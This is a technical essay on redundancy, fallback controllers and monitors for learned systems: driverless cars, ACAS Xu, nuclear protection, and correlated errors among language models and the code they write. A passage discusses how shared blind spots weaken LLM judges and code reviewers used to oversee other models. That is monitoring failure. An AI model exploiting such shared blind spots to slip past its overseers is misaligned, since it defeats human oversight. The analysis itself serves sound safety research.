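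- Hand-written rules. A rule can cap the train's speed in a station whatever the model recommends. It covers only the situations that its authors thought of.

A check can also measure the effect of a decision. In one example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a learned model controls a train's speed, and a safety controller brakes if a gyro sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. In another, pressure sensors stop the doors from trapping a passenger whom the camera missed. Neither check depends on the camera or the model.

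Many rules depend on the model. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is in the car's path" involves no learning, but if its list of pedestrians comes from the detector, it fails whenever the detector misses someone, even if its code has no bugs. A safe-distance rule that takes its distances from the detector has the same weakness.

*Planning for Mistakes* also mentions learned guardrails, such as a model that filters offensive replies suggested by another model. It argues that the two models are much less likely to fail together if they are largely independent and trained for different tasks. That may be true, but training them for different tasks doesn't make them independent, especially if both start from the same pre-trained weights. The same limit applies to language models that judge other models' answers.

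### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor that detects a problem needs something safe to switch to. In an arrangement often called a simplex architecture, a learned controller drives most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over when necessary. The fallback can be slow or uncomfortable as long as it keeps the vehicle safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, the switch might work like this:

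1. The learned controller proposes a speed for the next half-second.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would then be.
3. It calculates how much road the fallback would need to stop from there, which is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration.
4. If the car could still stop before the obstacle, the monitor lets the proposal through.
5. Otherwise, the fallback brakes immediately and keeps control until the car has stopped.

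Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The obstacle is 52 metres away. In half a second it will be 42 metres away, so the monitor lets the car continue. At the next check, another half-second would leave only 32 metres, so the fallback takes over and stops the car two metres short of the obstacle.

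The monitor needs to check the car's next position, because if it checked only the current one, it would accept 42 metres as enough, start braking at 32 metres, and let the car hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

Verification of the fallback covers only the conditions that its developers assumed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the fallback would start braking 42 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 12 metres per second. If the perception system hasn't detected the obstacle, the fallback has no distance to use in its calculation and never takes over.

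### A neural network for avoiding aircraft

A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to steer. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the answer in tables of about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer.

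Neural networks can approximate these tables. In *Policy Compression*, a network reduced the memory needed by a factor of 1,000 and performed better than the tables in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But good average results don't rule out a rare encounter in which the network turns the aircraft the wrong way.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid that keeps the parts of the tables where the network can't be trusted. Most of the work takes place before the flight:

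1. The developers train networks on the complete tables. Overfitting, which is usually a problem, is welcome here because the tables contain every case the network has to reproduce.
2. They divide the possible encounters into boxes. Each box covers a small range of distances and angles between the two aircraft.
3. For each box, verification software works out every piece of advice that the network could give there. If the tables give the same advice somewhere in that box, the box passes.
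4. The developers list the boxes that fail and store the matching parts of the tables.
5. During the flight, a check module finds the current box. If the box is on the list, the aircraft follows the table. Otherwise, it follows the network.

The switching condition depends only on the aircraft's relative position and headings, not on the network's confidence. Each stored box takes up 24 bytes. The stored boxes took up about 4 kilobytes for each of the two new network designs, or about 170 of the 304,000 boxes, and 974 kilobytes for networks from an earlier study, or about 40,600 boxes.

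These results cover only encounters at the same altitude and with one fixed speed for each aircraft, which the developers consider the worst case most of the time. Allowing for other speeds would require about 37 billion boxes, roughly 120,000 times as many. A fast verification tool handled many boxes within about 15 minutes, but a slower one needed at least 48 hours for the rest. If the slower tool took as long per box, it would need more than 600 years on the same equipment, although many computers could share the work.

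The guarantee is also looser than an exact match with the tables. In 87% of the boxes, the tables give only one piece of advice, so a network that passes must give it too. In the others, a network can pass by giving any advice that the tables give somewhere in the box. Each piece of advice might be reasonable on its own, but a left turn followed by a right turn could leave the aircraft on a collision course.

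This is why it matters to test a whole encounter, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked such a sequence for a neural-network version of an early prototype and found that the network was unsafe. Their result shows that checking one decision at a time is not enough, although it doesn't apply directly to the hybrid, whose developers used different networks and also compared the hybrid with the tables in simulated encounters.

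The hybrid works well for ensuring that the network reproduces the tables, but it doesn't protect against an error in the tables or a sensor that puts the other aircraft in the wrong place. It also needs a complete set of correct answers for a problem with only a few input numbers, and no such set exists for recognising pedestrians in camera images.

### Nvidia's two driving stacks

Nvidia, which makes chips and software for driverless cars, combines learned and conventional driving in its DRIVE AV product. Nvidia describes it as two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. In the end-to-end stack, a learned model turns sensor data into a driving plan. This stack runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and action. The other stack is safety-certified and includes perception and planning. In an announcement about the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia says the end-to-end stack does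 the core driving, while the "classical" stack provides redundancy and guardrails.

A diagram in the Chinese version of NVIDIA's product brief has labels for a verified end-to-end plan, a fallback plan, guardrails, and anomaly and uncertainty. These labels suggest that the car follows the learned plan if that plan passes certain checks and otherwise follows the fallback plan, much like the simplex arrangement.

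A "classical" stack that recognises pedestrians in camera images almost certainly uses trained networks to do it, even if programmers wrote its planning rules by hand. If both stacks learned from the same labelled images, they could miss the same person, and the guardrails would then approve a path that hits that person. The classical stack is more likely to help when both stacks detect the person but the learned planner chooses a bad path.

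*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, by Nvidia's vice president of automotive, Kani, reports that the CLA had the highest overall safety score of the 49 models tested in 2025 by Europe's independent car safety programme, Euro NCAP. The score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, and Euro NCAP did not test the car with one stack switched off, so the result can't show how much the second stack contributes. Kani gives no figures for how often the conventional stack intervenes or how often both stacks fail together.

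Experience without a human driver is still limited. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) describes a car that will run both stacks in parallel and could serve as a robotaxi. But Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects on the same Nvidia platform is yet a full commercial service on public roads.

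### A channel that may be perfect

Developers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two channels. But *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that they can multiply two probabilities if one channel is simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect, meaning that it contains no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

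The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one critical fault. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

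P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The right-hand side is an upper limit because an imperfect B might still work on a demand where A fails. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does.

The next step is to split the right-hand side into two factors:

P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB

Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. A hard demand can make B fail, but it can't put a fault into B. If pA is already known, learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time. The first factor is simply pA, which gives

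P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If B were instead a complex channel that failed on 1 in 100 demands, the system could fail on as many as 1 in 1,000.

The limit is an average, as with the difficulty function. If 100 projects each build a channel B, and 99 of those channels are perfect while one fails whenever A does, the resulting systems fail on average once in 100,000 demands. But 99 of the systems never fail from a design fault, and the other fails once in 1,000 demands.

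### What the bound assumes

The proof treats pA and pB as known, but assessors have to estimate them. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, an assessor should also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of a flaw that affects both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

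They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. The table shows how this value affects the result.

| A fails | B is imperfect | Shared flaw (C) | Limit on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |
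| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the third row, the two channels alone would justify a claim of 1 in 100 million, but C makes this almost irrelevant. Another method does not assume that beliefs about the channels are independent. If assessors are 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for pB, they can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address the same problem of dependent beliefs for a "quasi-perfect" channel.

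The bound also ignores hardware failures and assumes that almost nothing connects the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has much experience of estimating pB. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for software with a formal proof. But a proof only shows that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong.

Most learned monitors belong in the last row of the table. A single critical failure in the final tests proves that a channel is imperfect, and developers then have to replace it completely. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in its test set is therefore already known to be imperfect. Even a network with a perfect test score could not be proved correct, because nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian. Such networks may still prevent many accidents, but developers can't claim credit for that under this argument.

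A small network might be an exception if developers can check its outputs across its whole range of inputs. The one in the ACAS Xu hybrid, for example, might support a claim of perfection with respect to the tables. For most systems, though, a short program that checks one property is a better candidate for such a claim. Runtime verification tools can generate this program from a formal statement of the property.

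### When the check causes the problem

A monitor adds the risk of a false alarm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because the measured roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second. Its designers had assumed that such a roll was impossible and that the reading would mean a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, but the limit was wrong for an aircraft out of control.

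Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how good a monitor must be depends on what its alarms do. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect already brings a large benefit in preventing missed dangers. If a false alarm could be very harmful, they suggest a chance of 1 in a million, though about 1 in 1,000 could be enough if testing shows that false alarms are rare. A monitor whose alarm only prompts the pilots to look at a gauge doesn't need to be as reliable as one whose alarm resets their displays.

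Attempts to prevent false alarms can also disable a good monitor. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers were supposed to control the fuel pumps, but the one that the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate monitor was meant to warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms.

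The investigators recommended letting the monitor always raise the warning. Littlewood and Rushby prefer checking whether the fuel is in the right tanks, because this would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

Developers of driverless cars have a similar choice of what to check. They could make the car brake when the detector reports an obstacle, but that rule fails whenever the detector does. They could instead limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the stretch of road that a separate sensor has confirmed is clear. This rule doesn't depend on the detector, but it would also slow the car for every patch of road that the sensor can't measure, including harmless ones.

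## Do different language models, and the programs they write, fail independently?

Neither language models nor the programs they write fail independently. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than if they were guessing at random, even if different companies built them. Combining models usually works better than using an average model, but seldom better than using the best one. The exceptions so far are a method that learned how much weight to give each model, and some pairings of a human-written program with a generated one.

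A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, much of it from the internet, and then trained further on tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Developers often treat models from several companies as separate channels, having one write a program and another review it, or having several vote on an answer.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of models' answers collected by two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

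| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If both guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by random guessing. A comparator that relied on two HELM models disagreeing would miss about 60% of the cases in which both were wrong, because they gave the same wrong answer. These figures don't measure how often both models are wrong, so they can't replace the double-fault rate.

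Kim and colleagues looked for what makes two models agree on their errors. On HELM, a shared developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about seven points, a shared architecture eight, and the same increase in accuracy five. The effect of accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for developer and, on Hugging Face, architecture. So someone building a system from the best models of two different companies may find that their errors are more correlated than expected.

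Two models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts even if they had nothing in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, many people who don't know the capital of Australia independently say Sydney. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, but a system that relies on the two models disagreeing still fails when they give the same wrong answer.

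The same researchers simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some agreement between models is desirable because a few applicants may suit none of the jobs, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is likely to be rejected by the others too.

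### Allowing for accuracy and tempting answers

Counting how often two models agree makes accurate models look alike. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80% of them, however different their errors are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that addresses this problem. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. The error consistency that Meding and colleagues measured for image networks counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ.

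A simplified version without the probabilities uses the same formula as error consistency, but calculates chance agreement by assuming that two models with the given accuracies err independently and pick their wrong answers at random. With four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. Two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree by chance on 41.3%, and if they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49. The weaker pair disagrees three times as often, yet its errors are slightly more alike. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

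Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also allowed for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They put ten sets of questions to 38 models, some much newer, and asked each question five times. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Shared wrong answers were still more common than this stricter calculation predicted. The calculation doesn't allow for some questions being harder than others, so part of the excess comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

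They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together without looking at any failures. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compressed replies from two models together, much as a zip program would. If two replies share patterns, the joint file is hardly larger than a compressed file of one reply. They used scrambled copies of the replies to measure how much of the result came only from the characters each model tends to use, and removed that part.

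The excess of shared wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, was 0.167 for the group of model pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the group with the most different ones. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference (0.141 compared with 0.139). The compression measure might help a developer draw up a shortlist, but it predicts shared failure only weakly. Its rank correlation with shared failure was −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, and was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten sets. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of dissimilar models makes fewer errors, and even their most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than they would by chance.

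### Models that mark other models' work

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers because human experts are slow and expensive, but errors that the two models share distort the marks. Suppose a judge would answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and marks a model's answer as right if it matches its own. Suppose also that when the judge and the model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

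| Model | Really right | Wrong together with the judge | Same wrong answer as the judge | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 15 | 9 | 64 |
| Strong | 90 | 5 | 3 | 78 |

The weak model gets credit for nine mistakes that the judge shares, and the strong model loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong, so a true gap of 30 points between them shrinks to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

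Their judges could compare answers only with their own, but a judge given a reliable reference answer depends much less on what it knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), legal experts wrote reference answers, and two models scored other models' free-text answers against them. The resulting ranking closely matched one by human experts, who scored a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written each one. This method works for testing models, but in daily use there is no reference answer.

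The same problem affects a model that reviews code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula for forced diversity to a builder that makes mistakes and a checker that misses them. To measure how far the two share blind spots, he proposes a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the builder's flaws that the checker misses / share of independently planted flaws that it misses

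If a reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the flaws in the builder's code, the ratio is 3, and a test with planted flaws alone would understate the reviewer's miss rate in practice by a factor of three. Ghanem hypothesizes that models fail together when they build, defend and attack software, but he has not measured this ratio.

### When does combining answers help?

The Colombian benchmark also tested a vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 15 models of average accuracy had failed independently, a majority would have been right on about 98%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes doesn't reveal which one.

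Majority voting did not improve on the best model, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. But the 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would help someone who had no idea which model to choose. In this case, however, the models ranked in much the same order in most areas of law, so a developer with a few hundred test questions could have found a good one.

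The questions themselves cause some of the shared errors. Some of the hardest questions refer to a document that the models did not receive, or to a court ruling from after their training. Others are ambiguous, and one has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers also found that strong models from different companies had higher raw agreement in their answers than strong and weak models from the same company. Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so this result is weak evidence about whether their errors are similar.

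Forecasting gives a more encouraging result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, such as whether the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less by a certain date. He scored them by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). He trained two programs on 160 older questions to combine the 15 forecasts. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended, both programs were more accurate than any single model, simple averages or the median.

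Several differences could explain why combining models beat the best one here but not in the law test:

- Weights. In the law test, Command R counted as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it was right on only 57.7% of the questions. Douven's programs could give each model a different weight. The simpler of the two, which only adds up weighted forecasts, did about as well as a neural network, so the weights probably account for most of the gain.
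- Similar ability. On questions that no model could have seen in training, the gap between leading models and small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. Adding a slightly weaker forecaster does less harm than adding a much weaker one.
- Averaging. If one forecast is too high and another too low, their average can be better than either. Two wrong options on a multiple-choice question can't combine into the right one.

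Learning weights requires past questions with known answers, and the weights may stop working when a company updates its model. The result also needs repeating because the test had only 94 questions. The human prediction market remained substantially more accurate than the models. Manrique and colleagues did not test a weighted vote, so it is unclear whether one would have beaten Gemini.

### Forty-eight programs for the old radar problem

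In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each write the anti-missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million random inputs.

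At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That is less than four times as many, whereas the ratio for the students' programs was about ten, but one very bad program makes the agents' failures look more independent than they were. It failed 10,469 times, and about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

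Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three in a majority vote.

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the average for single programs is a poor guide to what voting adds, because the one bad program accounts for more than half of that average and 27 of the 48 programs never failed. A developer who picked one program at random would probably have got one that never failed. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, but nobody could have known this from the acceptance tests, which all 48 programs had passed.

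Almost all the failures that remained after the vote come from one mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Suppose two points are 10 units apart and the third is halfway between them, 0.1 units off the line. A circle with a radius of 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 125, so a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside the smaller circle.

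The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, and they failed together on exactly 419 inputs. The other published figures are consistent with this. If 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle error and fail on the same 419 inputs, then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three include at least two of those 18. That gives an average of 131 failures per group, the figure Ron and colleagues report.

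On this calculation, the circle error causes about 157 of the average program's 387 failures. Voting lowers that only to 131, and voting among five programs would still leave about 111. Voting almost eliminates the other 230 failures, which come mostly from the one bad program. So the vote protected very well against an unlucky choice of program but poorly against a mistake that more than a third of the programs shared.

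Cheap programs might be more useful for finding errors before installation than for voting afterwards. On those 419 inputs, 30 of the 48 programs disagreed with the other 18. A developer who compared all 48 on random inputs and investigated every disagreement would have found the circle error and could have fixed it. The comparison wouldn't have revealed the error if every agent had made it.

### How much of the possible gain does voting deliver?

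A single problem can't show what is typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, as well as problems that were too easy or too hard to show differences between models. They counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test, and compared the improvement from voting with what independence would have allowed:

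effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, less than half of the possible gain. The table gives the effectiveness for different kinds of group.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
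|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With the same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helps most, and changing the prompt hardly helps, even when the new prompt asks for an unconventional solution. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Five programs from one pair of weak models did slightly worse when they voted together than they did individually on average. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the strongest pair that included it had 0.97.

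Programs that fail on different inputs may still contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs. In a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most shared the mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Some of the students' shared mistakes also caused different programs to fail on different inputs. A vote can benefit from these differences, but they may not last when the inputs change.

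In this study, stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that stronger models were more alike. The studies used different measures. A program that runs out of time on a test gives no wrong answer for another program to match, and the weaker models shared many simple faults of this kind. Of 254 programs that were too slow on one problem, 209 came from four models. The study also left out the largest models available, so we can't tell from it whether the very best models would make the same mistakes as each other.

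### Pairing human programs with generated ones

If language models resemble each other, a program written by a model might be better paired with one written by a person than with one from another model. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small mathematical problems, using thousands of old contest entries by people and thousands of programs from 14 models. They removed the worst programs from each collection until the average failure rates matched. They then calculated how many times less often a pair fails than a single program, counting a pair as failing only if both of its programs fail.

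| Problem | Failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two generated programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in nearly all the comparisons, and in some parts of the 3n+1 results they did better than they would have if their failures were independent. This is a rare case of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. Still, the Factovisors pairs achieved less than 1% of the improvement that independence would give.

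The 3n+1 problem is to find the longest of certain number sequences that start between two given numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, programs written by people failed about 43% of the time, and those written by commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. Exactly 3,725 of the test cases have the larger number first, so many people probably assumed that the smaller one would always come first. The commercial models may have avoided this mistake because, as Almeida and colleagues acknowledge, solutions and discussions of such problems have long been available online. On a new problem with no published warnings, the mixed pair might have much less of an advantage.

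The most extreme figures in the study are the least useful. Pairing human programs with those from small open models on 3n+1 gave an improvement of 2.9 million times, far more than the 100,000 times expected from independent failures at that failure rate. The researchers call this result deceptive because nearly all of the reliability came from the human program. At such low failure rates, most of the programs left in a collection pass every test, so a single kind of fault can determine the result.

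Using different programming languages for the generated programs had a large benefit here, particularly when C++ was paired with Java. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit, and in the radar experiment the circle error appeared in all three languages. Changing the language may help with faults that depend on it, such as numbers too large for their type, but it does not correct mistakes in the geometry.

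The human programs were written before people routinely used language models. A programmer today may ask a model for help, so a company that pairs "human" code with generated code could be relying on the same model for both.

### Where the shared errors come from

Ghanem lists what two models may have in common, including training text, an ancestor model, training methods and the software around them. Buying from a second company changes some of these but probably not the training text, because companies collect much of the same public material. He cites an analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. They could have done so because they all learned from the same flawed code, or because secure C is hard to write.

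A proper test of whether shared training text causes shared failures would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their errors. None of these studies did that. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorised published solutions were not the cause, because memorisation would have made the strongest models' failures the most correlated, and they were the least correlated. The models could still have learned the same bad habits from shared text without memorising any particular program.

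Models can also inherit errors from each other. Developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's answers, a process called distillation, or start from its weights. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of them built from a related language-only model, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers know of no publicly stated connection between them. Comparing those two models' answers would therefore reveal almost none of the errors they share. None of these studies isolated the effect of distillation by training models with and without another model's answers.

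Ambiguous specifications are the easiest cause to examine because anyone can read them. The radar specification doesn't define the direction in which a program should measure certain angles. Both directions are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the limited-precision comparison that the task requires, so some of the Gemini programs failed. Four students made a similar mistake with cosines.

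But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems with precise instructions and one correct result, and the failures were still strongly correlated. Ron and colleagues attribute most of their experiment's errors to weaknesses in the specification, yet their own analysis suggests that the circle error came from a mistake in geometry. A clearer specification would have prevented the angle problem but probably not the circle error, because the instructions already asked whether the points fit inside a circle, and 30 programs got that right.

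## What must a developer show before relying on diversity?

Before relying on a second channel, a developer has to show how often both channels fail on the same demand. The developer can measure this by testing the channels together, but not by testing them separately. Joint testing takes so many demands that a developer can usually prove only a modest claim.

### Why developers want to multiply

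A system that fails with probability p on each demand gets through N demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough demands to push this probability down to 5%:

N = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million demands takes about 3 million failure-free demands. Showing that two channels each fail less than once in 1,000 demands takes only 3,000 failure-free demands per channel. If the developer may multiply the two rates, 6,000 demands are enough instead of 3 million. But two separate claims at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true, so each channel needs about 3,700 demands to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

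*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how such tests work under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a misread image. The tester must fix the test length and the number of permitted failures in advance. If the system fails after 2.9 million demands, the tester can't simply extend the test, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A plan that permits one failure needs about 4.7 million demands. The standard sets no confidence level, and its example uses 67%, at which a system exactly at the limit would pass one time in three. Raising the level to 99% would take more than four times as much driving.

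The demands also have to be separate events. At 30 images a second, 3,000 images might show one pedestrian for 100 seconds. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, by Gottschalk and colleagues, assumes that images taken less than a metre apart are closely related and those taken 10 metres apart are nearly unrelated.

### Mobileye's argument for driverless cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies the multiplication argument to driving. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Proving a rate of one per billion hours directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again.

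They propose three perception subsystems, each engineered separately and using a different technology. Each one judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. A subsystem can make two kinds of serious mistake: it can miss a real danger, or it can report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. For each kind, they assume that any two subsystems satisfy

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(one fails) × P(the other fails)

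Here c is a limit on the ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, which is 1 for independent subsystems. The majority can miss a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same holds for ghosts, and together

P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of driving would be enough. The hours can come from recordings, so developers could repeat the test after every major update.

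The algebra is correct and doesn't require full independence, but the result depends on c, as the following table shows. In the middle column, each subsystem has a miss rate and a ghost rate of one in 77,000 hours, which is just low enough for the system to meet a target of one mistake in a billion hours if c is 1. The last column gives the failure-free hours each subsystem needs for the system to meet that target, with 95% confidence in each miss and ghost rate.

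| c | Limit on the system's mistakes | Hours needed per subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion hours | 230,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 23 million |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues never measure c. They argue that it should be small because of how the sensors work. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, so the two would make different kinds of mistake. That difference is doubtful, because fog also reduces a lidar's range and the number of points it returns, and the lidar can then miss a pedestrian just as a camera does. The argument also covers only the physics of the sensors, and not a labelling rule that leaves people out, a parked van that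 blocks every sensor's view or an error in the car's clock.

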